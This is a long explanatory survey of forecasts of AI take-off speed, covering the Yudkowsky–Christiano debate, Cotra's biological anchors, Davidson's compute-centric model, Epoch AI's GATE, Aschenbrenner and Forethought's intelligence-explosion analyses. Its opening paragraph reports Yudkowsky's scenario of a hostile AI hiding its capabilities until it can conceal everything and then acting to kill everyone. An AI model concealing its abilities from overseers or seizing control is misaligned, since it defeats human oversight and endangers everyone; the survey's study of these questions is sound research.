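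Yudkowsky also expected slow adoption to hide what early systems could do. He noted that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the remaining delay was bureaucratic. A company might have the technology for a true self-driving car and still be waiting for approval when a more advanced system ended the world. An AI with hostile aims would add to the concealment by waiting while it could hide only 95% of what it was doing, then acting once it could hide everything. He therefore expected economic growth to stay at around 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. Christiano's picture of growth at 3,000% a year did not describe his view.

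Another reply was that steady improvement can still cross a threshold suddenly. Language models had become steadily better at predicting text, but the writer Gwern argued, in a comment quoted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano*, that their scores don't show the point at which a model becomes useful. If an AI's effective IQ tripled every year, the rise from 5 to 15 would lead to a minor paper, while the rise from 66 to 200 would change society completely, even though the rate of growth was the same.

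This is a good objection to predicting dates from a trend line. It is weaker as an argument that AI research will speed up suddenly, because researchers can do the parts of the work that an AI can't yet do. Even if the AI suddenly becomes able to do the work alone, what it and its users can do together will have improved gradually.

The exchange about self-improvement bears most directly on AI research. Yudkowsky accepted that mediocre self-improvers would precede great ones but thought the interval might be a month, or an hour. He argued that people took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, a short time by evolution's standards. He also repeated his comparison with the nuclear pile and its threshold.

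Christiano answered with a way to estimate the interval. At some point AI will contribute as much to further progress as people do, which is essentially Bostrom's crossover. If AI systems then take about a year to become twice as useful, the take-off will last about a year rather than weeks. He asked why AI should overtake people only once it can double its abilities in ten seconds, when it could overtake them as soon as it improves about as fast as they do.

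Yudkowsky had no direct answer. He doubted that "roughly as fast as the humans" meant anything for the strange prototypes he had in mind. Christiano's estimate assumes that companies use AI for research as soon as it helps. Christiano accepted that a sudden take-off was very likely if companies refused to use AI this way, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds.

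Yudkowsky also objected to Christiano's claim that a slower take-off means AI affects the world sooner, because people who expect a slow take-off usually expect AI's large effects to come later.

### The Olympiad forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to bet against each other because both expected useful AI products in the near term. Christiano suggested that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's programming model, would quickly reach some starting level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two years would greatly surprise him, so they had little to bet on.

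Christiano eventually gave an 8% chance that AI would be capable of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores by solving five of the six problems.

Yudkowsky had given the outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano had. Someone who had considered their views equally likely should therefore now favour Yudkowsky's by about two to one, if the forecasts followed from those views. That is doubtful, because the question was about how fast AI would improve at mathematics, and fast progress can be smooth. DeepMind's systems had come within one point of gold a year earlier, so a slightly worse version did come first.

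### From world output to research

The economic test had problems of its own. One is that a take-off can pass it and still be very fast. In a comment on a later forum post, *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano imagined AI that can replace human workers completely and whose output triples every year. If human output keeps growing by 3% a year, the economy develops like this:

| Year | AI output as a share of human output | Growth in world output over the past year |
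|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | – |
| 1 | 4% | 6% |
| 2 | 12% | 11% |
| 3 | 34% | 24% |
| 4 | 100% | 53% |
| 5 | 291% | 101% |

World output more than doubles over the first four years and then doubles in the fifth, so the take-off counts as slow. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, world output would grow by only about two-thirds in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the take-off would count as fast. Few people living through either take-off would notice much difference. In that comment, Christiano raised his odds of a fast take-off from 30% to between 40% and 50%.

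Another problem is how economists measure output. Suppose AI makes half of the goods in a fixed basket ten times cheaper and leaves the price of the rest unchanged. The same money buys about 1.8 times as much. If that half becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the money buys almost twice as much. A thousandfold difference in what AI can do barely raises measured output, because the goods that AI has not affected make up nearly all the cost.

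Daniel Kokotajlo, the corresponding author of AI Impacts' historical check, objected to defining take-off by world output at all. He argued that people could, and probably would, lose the ability to prevent an AI catastrophe well before growth accelerates. A definition based on growth might then date the take-off to a time when it was already too late to do anything about it.

The test also barely measures what happens inside AI companies. In the 2021 debate Christiano guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI R&D, or roughly 0.01% of world output. If the same money had suddenly bought ten times as much research, the extra research, valued at its old cost, would have added less than 0.1% to world output. Larger effects would have come only after the results reached customers. Yudkowsky's point about regulation applies to that step, but much less to a company that uses its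 own AI to write its own code.

Yudkowsky's doubts about adoption are therefore a strong objection to the economic test but a much weaker one to early acceleration in research. The argument shifted toward research during the chat. Christiano said that at some point AI would make people and AI together twice as good at advancing AI, and he asked what would happen before and after that.

Yudkowsky asked what would count as a speed-up. He wondered whether it would be enough for AI to design a better chip that let someone write a paper in one month instead of two, or whether journal editors would also have to work twice as fast. Christiano meant the output of the whole field, including the effects of its actual bottlenecks. When Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure this ("What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?"), Christiano proposed tracking how quickly the computing power needed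 for a given task falls, or how quickly results improve at fixed spending. Yudkowsky thought the first measure would be interesting to know but saw no clear reason to think it important.

Both proposals are meant to measure the pace of progress directly, without waiting for the economy to respond. Christiano also gave an example in which, after AI first doubles the speed of research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, all the doublings after the first would fit into a single year, and annual figures for world output might not show any of them in time.

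## 2020 to 2023: models in which partial automation brings AGI closer

In the 2021 debate, Christiano asked how fast research would go before and after AI doubled its speed. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had a model they could use to answer this. The calculations in the best-known forecast of the time left out AI's help with research, and a detailed model that included it appeared only in 2023.

### Biological anchors

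Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to date transformative AI (TAI), which here means AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times as fast. Her method treats computing power as the main thing missing. It has three steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train TAI with the algorithms of 2020. Comparisons with biology, such as the amount of computation a human brain performs, give a very wide range. The median is about 10^35 FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps).
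2. Estimate how quickly better algorithms will reduce that requirement.
3. Estimate how quickly training runs will grow as chips get cheaper and companies spend more.

TAI arrives in the year when the largest training run meets the requirement. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, so the median requirement was twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) higher. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become twice as efficient every 2.5 years and that a dollar would buy twice as much computation in about the same time. Over 30 years, these two trends together give a factor of about 17 million, or a little over seven orders of magnitude. Larger budgets would have to supply most of the rest. Her median date was about 2050.

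Much of the uncertainty comes from how long a model has to work before it gets feedback on its performance. If that takes a month instead of ten seconds, training needs about 100,000 times as much computation.

This method fixes the course of both efficiency trends in advance, regardless of what AI can do along the way. A system that could do half of all AI research in 2045 would not make the 2050 date any earlier. Cotra did not argue that such help would be negligible, but leaving it out gives the same result as assuming that AI progress speeds up only after AGI.

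In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for transformative AI (TAI) from 2050 to 2040, a change also reported in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022). She gave TAI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2050. One reason for the change was that she now thought it would be enough for AI to automate most of the tasks in machine-learning research, because that would speed up AI progress many times over.

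### The gap between 20% and 100%

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, kept Cotra's threshold and added a lower one. He asked how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate them all. He weighted each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means businesses would profit from using the AI and could adapt to it within a year. "Automate" means there are also enough chips to run enough copies to replace everyone doing the task.

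His take-off therefore starts well before AGI, when AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output if people used it wherever it was profitable. It ends about where Bostrom's begins.

The distance between the two thresholds is the effective-compute gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train the stronger AI than the weaker one. Davidson's best guess was four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible. His evidence points in different directions:

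- He put the requirement for AGI at 10^36 FLOP, and the largest training run so far had used about 3 × 10^24, so the gap could not exceed about 11.5 orders of magnitude. He also thought that AI trained with 10^27 FLOP would still fall short of 20% of tasks, which lowers the limit to nine.
- GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude.
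- Among people, a 10% larger brain goes with about five extra IQ points. He extrapolated this "heroically" to a brain ten times as large and got a gap of only one or two orders of magnitude.
- Jobs are hard to automate in part, because the tasks within them depend on each other. AI that is useful enough to take over a fifth of the work may therefore come only shortly before AI that can do all of it.

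The brain comparison is the weakest of these because it treats ability as a single scale. AI can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so it could automate 20% of tasks long before the rest.

The size of the gap largely determines whether the model shows AI progress speeding up before AGI or only after it. If the gap is one order of magnitude, companies could cross it in under two years just by spending more, and partly automated research would have little time to speed up progress. If it is eight orders of magnitude, crossing it would take more than 15 years without AI's help, so AI would have plenty of time to shorten the process.

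### How AI's work feeds back into research

Davidson's model moves forward in small steps of time. At each step it goes through the same loop:

1. Multiply software efficiency by the computation a dollar buys and by the dollars spent on the largest training run. The result is the effective compute in that run.
2. Work out from this what share of tasks AI can do.
3. Add AI's labour to that of human researchers, in both software and hardware research.
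4. Calculate how much this research improves algorithms and chips, and how much AI's work elsewhere raises world output and so the money available for training.
5. Return to the first step with the new figures.

The fourth step needs an equation for how research turns into progress. A standard one in growth economics, written here for software, is

(1/S) × dS/dt = θ × S^(−φ) × E^λ

S is software efficiency, the effective compute each real operation provides, and the left side is its growth rate. E is the research done per year by people and AI together, and θ is a scaling constant. The exponent λ is 1 if doubling the research done at once doubles progress, and less than 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures diminishing returns. When it is positive, the same research produces less percentage growth as software improves.

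Davidson estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative software research produces 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. With λ at 1, φ is therefore 1/1.25, or 0.8. If the amount of research per year stayed constant, each doubling of efficiency would then take about 1.7 times as long as the one before. For hardware, he estimated five doublings of efficiency per doubling of cumulative research, so φ is 0.2 and returns diminish much more slowly.

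The amount of research must therefore grow to keep progress steady, and AI is a new source of research. Its contribution multiplies the gains from adding people. If companies double their human effort and automation doubles what that effort achieves, research input rises fourfold.

Once AI does all the research, E may rise in proportion to S, because more efficient software lets a company run more copies on the same chips. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ − φ). If λ is 1 and φ is 0.8, the growth rate keeps rising, and each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. With the same φ but λ below 0.8, each doubling would take longer than the last. Davidson thought it more likely than not that software progress would keep accelerating after AGI, and his later work on the question starts from full automation.

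### Why smooth automation ends steeply

Until then, the tasks that AI can't do limit how fast research can go. If every project needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, Amdahl's law applies: automating 50% of the work makes research at most 2x as fast, automating 90% at most 10x, and automating 99% at most 100x. Automating the first 50% adds as much speed as going from 90% to about 91%.

This has a surprising effect when automation advances at an even rate. In Davidson's model, it would take about 12 years to cross the gap through human investment alone. Let f be the share of tasks that AI has taken over, let it rise evenly from 20% to 100% along the way, and let the whole crossing speed up by 1/(1 − f). Each step then takes a fraction 1 − f of its former time. That fraction averages 0.4 between the two ends, so the crossing takes

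12 × 0.4 = 4.8 years

| Share of tasks automated | Pace | Years since 20% | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25x | 0 | 4.8 years |
| 50% | 2x | 2.9 | 1.9 years |
| 80% | 5x | 4.5 | 3.6 months |
| 90% | 10x | 4.7 | 4 weeks |
| 99% | 100x | 4.8 | 7 hours |

The pace in this calculation rises continuously, but it doubles from 5x to 10x in under three months, so the last months would feel like a sudden take-off to someone living through them. The AGI-first picture is right about this rapid acceleration at the end, even if the gradual picture is right about how automation proceeds.

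The date of AGI, however, depends mostly on the earlier period, when the speed-up is still small. If a shortage of experiment compute kept the pace of research from ever exceeding 2x, reaching AGI would take 6.7 years, 5.3 years less than without help from AI. Removing the limit altogether would save only another 1.9 years. Partial automation could therefore bring AGI much closer even if research never runs at 10x or 100x.

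Davidson's simulation of the full model gives a crossing of about five years, close to the 4.8 years calculated above. The agreement is partly luck, because the short calculation's simplifications partly offset each other. It speeds up everything equally, including the growth of budgets, and ignores diminishing returns, both of which shorten the crossing. But it also ignores that AI may do far more of each automated task than people did, which lengthens it.

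That last possibility matters because research may not need its tasks in fixed proportions. Testing ten versions of an idea can make up for a poor guess about which version will work, provided there are chips to test them on. Davidson's model allows for this with a formula from economics:

E = (average of xᵢ^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Here xᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, and ρ is a number below zero. The lower it is, the more a shortage of one task holds back the rest. If AI can do an unlimited amount of its tasks and people divide themselves among the others, research input rises by a factor of

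(1/(1 − f))^(1 − 1/ρ)

Davidson's best guess for ρ was −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating half the tasks could then multiply research input by up to 8 instead of 2, and automating three-quarters could multiply it by up to 64 instead of 4. If AI did ten times as much of each automated task as people did of each remaining one, automating half the tasks would multiply research input by about 4.6. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the exponent approaches 1 and the fixed-proportions result returns.

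Automating half the work therefore speeds it up by at most 2x under fixed proportions, but by at least 2x in Davidson's model. He based his value of ρ on evidence from the wider economy that he called only weakly relevant. The 2x minimum also assumes that people spend no time checking AI's work.

He added a further limit because research also needs inputs other than human and AI labour. Hardware research needs machines and equipment, and his "wild guess" was that unlimited AGIs would speed it up about 100 times if the equipment stayed the same. Software research needs compute for experiments.

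### How long the take-off lasts

Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with different values for its uncertain inputs, then adjusted the results by judgement. He raised the chance of a take-off shorter than a year by about ten percentage points, mainly because AI's abilities could jump across even a large gap. Otherwise he made take-offs about 30% longer to allow for delays in deploying AI and collecting training data. He gave separate probabilities for how long AI would take to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating 100%, in the whole economy and in AI R&D alone (including hardware research).

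| Chance that take-off is no longer than this | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy (years) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| AI R&D (years) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 25 |

Take-off is longer when measured by the automation of AI R&D rather than of the wider economy, because that measure starts earlier. AI research may be easier to automate than most work, so by the time AI could do 20% of the economy's tasks, it might already be doing 40% of the tasks in AI research. Even if research tasks must be done in fixed proportions, automating 40% of them allows a speed-up of about 1.7x. Anyone who waits until AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks may therefore miss the start of the acceleration.

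In the simulations, very short take-offs can happen without a sudden jump to AGI. They come mainly from a small gap combined with a rapid rise in spending, as companies put a much larger share of the world's chips into a single training run. Sometimes AI has also automated a good deal of research before the measured take-off period begins. Christiano had argued that AI progress would probably be continuous and that take-off would therefore be slow. Davidson agreed about continuity but found that a continuous take-off could still be over within a year.

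The simulations also show that the acceleration comes late. Each figure below is a median doubling time, in years, at a given distance from full automation.

| Years before full automation | Software efficiency | Computation per dollar | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Five years before full automation, software improves only about 1.2 times as fast as it did five years earlier, and some of that speedup comes from hiring more people. The figure rises to 2.4 times two years before full automation and more than 14 times one year before. A researcher who measured the pace at the five-year point could easily conclude that AI was making no difference. World output would probably take longer to double than the table shows, because the model leaves out delays between developing AI and using it.

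Davidson expected superintelligence within a year of AGI unless people chose to slow down. AGI would multiply the labour available for software research more than tenfold, and he estimated that software efficiency was already doubling roughly once a year.

### How much sooner AGI arrives

Davidson estimates that help from weaker AI systems brings AGI about six years closer than in Cotra's method, because these systems improve software and hardware and enlarge the economy that pays for training. Faster growth in the share of world output spent on training brings AGI another two years closer, though other parts of the model delay it.

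| Computation needed for AGI (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Gap (orders of magnitude) | TAI, Cotra's method | Full automation, Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 3 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 4 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 6 | 2062 | 2050 |

Full automation of cognitive work is a harder target than TAI, so the table understates the difference. Over the full range of assumptions, the model's median was 2043, compared with 2053 for Cotra's method using the same estimates of what training would require. Part of that ten-year difference arises because an AI system can often make up for a smaller training run by working longer on each problem, for example by producing 100 answers and picking the best. This effect is separate from AI's help in research, and including it brings AGI about five years closer under the model's best-guess assumptions.

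Yudkowsky had objected that people who expect a slow take-off usually expect AI's large effects to come later, whereas Christiano claimed that a slower take-off brings them sooner. Both patterns appear in Davidson's model. If the computation needed for AGI stays fixed, a narrower gap between useful AI and AGI means that useful AI comes later and has less time to help. In the simulations, narrowing the gap enough to shorten the take-off by two years delays AGI by about three years. But if AGI is easy to build, the gap is probably small and companies can cross it quickly, so AGI comes early and the take-off is fast. When people disagree about how hard AGI is, those who expect a slower take-off will therefore tend to expect large effects later, as Yudkowsky described.

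### How the forecast aged

With Davidson's settings, his model originally forecast AGI in 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. With newer data, the same model puts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

He deliberately chose one of the slow inputs, the rate at which algorithms improve. Most measurements available in 2023 showed algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years, but he followed Cotra in assuming 2.5 years for the algorithms that matter for AGI. He noted that a faster rate would bring AGI two to five years closer.

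Cotra's forecast fared similarly. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, concludes that most of her disputed assumptions held up but that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

More spending on chips and faster human progress on algorithms would also have moved the dates in this direction, so these revisions are not evidence that AI sped up research as early as Davidson's model implies. Testing the feedback would require measuring how much of the progress came from AI's work, and the model's results suggest that this share would be small until a few years before AGI.

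### GATE: investment as a choice

Davidson set the growth of investment by hand. In his model, spending accelerates once the world "wakes up" to AI, which happens when AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy by the research group Epoch AI, an imaginary planner decides how much to invest instead. Each year, the planner divides output between consumption, computer chips, research on hardware and software, and other equipment. The planner's goal is to maximize the total value of people's consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less.

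A chip factory takes roughly two years to build and bring into production, and suppliers of specialised equipment cannot expand quickly. In GATE, therefore, once computing power is being added at a high rate, doubling that rate raises the cost more than fourfold. Chips in the model also lose about 30% of their value each year to wear and obsolescence. Both assumptions slow the take-off, as do upper limits on how efficient hardware and software can become.

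GATE keeps the idea of a gap. If C is the effective compute behind the best AI, including the benefit of letting it work longer, the share of tasks it can automate is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C/C₀) / log(T/C₀)

Here f₀ is the small share of tasks already automated, C₀ is the compute at which that share begins to rise, and T is the compute at which it reaches 100%. If T is 10,000 times C₀, each tenfold increase in compute between them automates about another quarter of the tasks.

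The main difference for early acceleration is in the research equation. It has the same form as the one above, but E is now the money invested in research, regardless of whether people or AI systems do the work. AI speeds up research in GATE only by making the economy richer, which leaves more to invest. A coding system that doubled its developers' output but earned nothing would not speed up research in the model. GATE therefore leaves out AI's direct contribution to AI research, which is the effect that matters most inside an AI company. It also leaves out AI's effect on research in the rest of the economy.

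Epoch AI's model still gives an earlier date for full automation than Davidson's original model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* puts that date at 2034 under the median settings of Epoch AI's model. Epoch AI does not present such results as its own forecasts and considers the model's numbers much less reliable than the general patterns.

An optional part of GATE makes the planner unsure whether automation will ever be complete. The planner considers several possible automation curves that are identical at first, but all except one level off before 100%. While automation is partial, the planner can't rule out a later plateau. A cautious planner invests less and later, which weakens the feedback during the years when the gradual account most depends on it.

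## 2024 to 2025: scenarios that still start the acceleration at full automation

By 2023 Davidson had used a model to estimate how much AI might speed up research before full automation, but several well-known scenarios from the next two years still placed the main acceleration after full automation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and the research group Forethought began their analysis at the point where AI can do all of AI research, because the number of researchers would then jump. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a different jump, from a new kind of AI that owes little to today's language models. If AI already speeds up research before full automation, the extra researchers make less difference, but Byrnes's new kind of AI could still appear abruptly.

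### A hundred million automated researchers

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) forecast that by 2027 there would be AGI, which he defined as AI that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. He based this on past trends. Effective compute had grown by about five orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4, with better algorithms contributing about half an order of magnitude a year, and he expected it to grow by roughly five more in the four years after GPT-4.

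Once AGI took over the work on algorithms, he claimed, a decade of algorithmic progress (another five orders of magnitude) would fit into a year or less. His argument starts from the number of automated researchers that the world's AI chips could run in 2027:

1. AI companies have tens of millions of chips, each costing about $1 an hour. (He counts in A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020.)
2. At the price of GPT-4 Turbo, a dollar buys about 33,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model produces. Thirty million chips therefore produce about a trillion tokens an hour.
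3. A person thinks at perhaps 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so a trillion tokens an hour match the thinking of almost 170 million people. He rounds this up to 200 million.
4. Half the chips go to experiments and training, which leaves about 100 million human-equivalents.

The shakiest assumption is that a far more capable model would cost about as much per token as GPT-4 Turbo. Aschenbrenner assumed this because efficiency gains had kept prices roughly level until then. But even if the price were a thousand times higher, there would still be 100,000 automated researchers, far more than the few hundred people at a leading lab.

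He treats the increase in research effort as roughly millionfold but infers only a tenfold rise in the pace of algorithmic progress. If the pace rises as a fixed power of research effort, that power is one-sixth, and each doubling of effort would speed up algorithmic progress by just 12%.

The gap between a million and ten is his allowance for experiment compute, which would not grow with the workforce. Automated researchers would have to get ten times as much out of the same chips, which he thought they could do. Colleagues at AI labs told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments would cut compute use by a factor of three to ten on most projects. Researchers can also test many ideas at small scale. The first Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed only eight chips for a few days.

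James Bradbury, a friend of Aschenbrenner's, raised an objection that Aschenbrenner found compelling. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the labs produce most of the progress at the frontier. If extra labour helps so much, the academics should be contributing more. Part of the reason they don't must be that they can't see the labs' code or results and have few chips. Automated researchers would have the code and the results but would still have to share the chips.

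### What his scenario leaves out

Aschenbrenner expected little from partial automation. If AI does 70% of the work, he argued, the other 30% soon becomes the bottleneck, so the rise in algorithmic progress would be "relatively small" even with very good assistants. By Amdahl's law, automating 70% gives a labour uplift of 3.3x. If limited compute removes a quarter of the gain, as in Greenblatt's example, algorithms improve 2.75 times as fast, which is small only compared with 10x. Raising 3.3 to the one-sixth power gives a much lower figure, 1.2x, but this probably understates the early gains, because the exponent is an average over a millionfold increase in labour, and limited compute holds research back most at the far end of that range.

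Aschenbrenner also expected the equivalent of 100 million "junior software engineer interns" to arrive before the automated researchers, within a couple of years of mid-2024. A lab with that much engineering labour would have automated a large part of its work. It could still progress slowly if only good ideas and chips were in short supply, but that would make it harder to believe his claim that careful engineering saves so much compute. A very large number of competent engineers could, for example, check experiments for bugs.

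His timeline extrapolates straight trend lines and doesn't allow for AI speeding up the research. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress over the second half of his four years, effective compute would grow by 1.75 orders of magnitude a year instead of 1.25. The last 2.5 orders of magnitude would then take 17 months instead of 24, so AGI would come seven months sooner. The correction is modest because his forecast leaves so little time for the feedback to work, and it would be far larger over Cotra's 30 years.

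AI assistance before full automation changes the size of the later jump in pace more than its date. If algorithms are already improving at 2.75 times the old rate, automated researchers who raise that to 10 times the old rate multiply the current pace by 3.6.

Aschenbrenner had another reason to expect a late jump, at least in the economy. Businesses must rebuild their routines around each imperfect AI tool, and this may take so long that a complete "drop-in remote worker" arrives first. Companies could use it without changing their routines, so much of the economic value would come all at once. The argument is weaker inside an AI lab because, as he noted, AI researchers know their own job unusually well and have strong incentives to build models that are good at it.

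He also allowed that the last 10% of a researcher's job might prove hard to automate. Systems in 2026 or 2027 would then nearly be able to do the job, and the tenfold acceleration would begin by 2028. This is close to the gradual picture, except that he expected almost no speed-up from the systems that could nearly do the job.

### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson asked whether a tenfold pace of AI progress would be brief or would accelerate further if the amount of hardware stayed fixed.

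They began with a toy model. One AI writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can run two AIs. Further improvements are harder to find. If the next doubling takes six papers, two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two AIs finish it in a month and a half, and the next doubling takes about five weeks. Within the model, efficiency then becomes infinite after eight months.

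The outcome depends on one number, the returns to software research, r. It is the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. ("Software doubles" means that the same chips do twice as much useful thinking, whether through more copies of an AI or better ones.) Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, while the workforce has grown by a factor of 2. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

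2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1, the two effects cancel out. Each doubling is quicker than the last when r is above 1 and slower when r is below 1. Davidson's 2023 figure of 1.25 for software was an estimate of r.

Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes one month:

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Fifth doubling | Time to 32 times the starting level | Time to about 1,000 times |
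|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 135% | 100 days | 9.9 months | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 100% | 30 days | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 89% | 19 days | 4 months | 6.3 months |
| 3 | 63% | 5 days | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

The "explosion" and "fizzle" rows differ less in the first few months than they do later. Even with r at 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold within a year, which Forethought considers roughly comparable to the recent yearly growth in AI capacity from software and hardware together. The next thirtyfold gain then takes years in a fizzle, but weeks or days in an explosion.

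Researchers can estimate r before full automation by comparing the growth of the research workforce with the growth in efficiency. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. After adding gains that these figures miss, such as new capabilities, Forethought arrived at 1 to 4. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because all the historical progress had taken place while researchers were gaining computing power.

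Training could also slow the process, since each new model may take months to train. But labs could use part of their efficiency gains to train faster. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a lab can cut the time to a third and use the remaining factor of ten to train a stronger model. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an explosion but not prevent it.

### How large the explosion might be

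*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) turns this reasoning into a simulation. The simulation starts when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. Computing power stays constant.

Their estimate of r again starts from image recognition and goes through a series of adjustments:

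| Consideration | Running estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of training image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning and better prompts | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to invent new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Researchers will have used up the easier improvements by 2030 | 1.2 |

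The final figure is just above the dividing line, and the adjustments are much larger than that gap. For the second row, Davidson and Houlden doubled the estimate. They chose this factor from between 1.7, which small machine-learning experiments suggest, and 2.5, which studies of human productivity suggest. Had they used 1.7, r would have been about 1. They give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r and a chance of about 60% that progress keeps accelerating at first.

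Davidson and Houlden also needed an estimate of the initial speed-up. Surveys of AI researchers gave factors of 10, 21 and 28, depending on the question. A simple economic model gave 15. In that model, thirty times as many researchers multiply the pace by only 2.8, because people who work in parallel duplicate each other's efforts, and thinking thirty times as fast multiplies it by another 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32.

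Finally, software cannot improve forever. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* offers a guess that software could become six to sixteen orders of magnitude more efficient after full automation, with r falling towards zero along the way. Much of that range comes from guesses about how far a learning algorithm could surpass the human brain. In a comment on the paper's forum version, one author agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

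The simulation gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten do. A year of progress means a year at the recent overall rate, half of which came from more computing power. Three years of progress in one year therefore requires software to advance six times as fast as before. These results are less extreme than Aschenbrenner's main forecast and much less extreme than Bostrom's transitions of days or weeks.

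### What Forethought says about the years before

Neither paper denies that AI speeds up research before it can do all the research itself. Forethought expects AI that can automate most research tasks to arrive before AI that can automate all of them, and to speed up software progress considerably. Its evidence in March 2025 was anecdotal. Several AI researchers reported that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had roughly doubled their productivity while programming.

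Davidson and Houlden add that these weaker systems may make the easiest improvements, leaving less for full automation to achieve. They therefore suspect their methods overstate the initial speed-up, and chose a cautious figure.

Their figure of 8x also compares the pace after full automation with the pace from 2020 to 2024, so it includes any speed-up before full automation and may overstate the sudden leap. In their economic model, making every researcher think three times as fast multiplies the pace of software progress by the square root of three, or 1.7. If AI had already done this just before full automation, the remaining leap would be 4.6x.

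The starting point depends partly on how full automation is defined. Davidson and Houlden considered a weaker definition, in which AI multiplies research labour by 10, and a stronger one, in which it multiplies it by 100,000. The explosion starts slowly and builds up under the weaker definition, but much of it has already happened by the starting point under the stronger one. They also ran a version in which AI's help grows gradually from its 2025 level to full automation, and reached the same broad conclusion that progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than three times as fast and might be more than ten times as fast.

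Early acceleration could even weaken the later explosion, because some of the software gains would come before full automation. Under their assumptions, r falls by about 0.17 for every tenfold improvement in software. If AI's help let a lab reach full automation with software ten times better, and correspondingly less hardware, than it would otherwise have had, r would start at about 1.03 instead of 1.2. With software a hundred times better, r would start at 0.86, and progress would slow down after the initial burst.

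So the criticism applies only partly to Forethought's papers. They describe what happens after a certain point and mostly don't model the period before it, but they reject the assumption that this period is uneventful. Aschenbrenner did make that assumption, though his own figures give it little support.

### A new kind of AI

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, rejects the assumption behind all of this, that the AI now helping with research belongs to the same line of development as the AI that will matter most. He predicts that language models will never become superintelligent, whatever their developers add to them, and that someone will eventually discover a different kind of learning algorithm, similar to the one in the human brain. He guesses that AGI is 5 to 25 years away.

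Byrnes cites the human brain as evidence that a better algorithm exists. The brain's design has to be simple enough to fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after the split from chimpanzees. Yet humans invented farming, science and rockets without any change to this design. He concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" which language models lack. A single gaming graphics card might provide enough computing power to train a human-level AI that had this core.

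Once the new method shows any sign of being a path to AGI, he expects that reaching superintelligence will take at most 30 person-years of further research and at most two calendar years. A single training run might even be enough. By his reading, the comparable estimate in AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, is millions of person-years.

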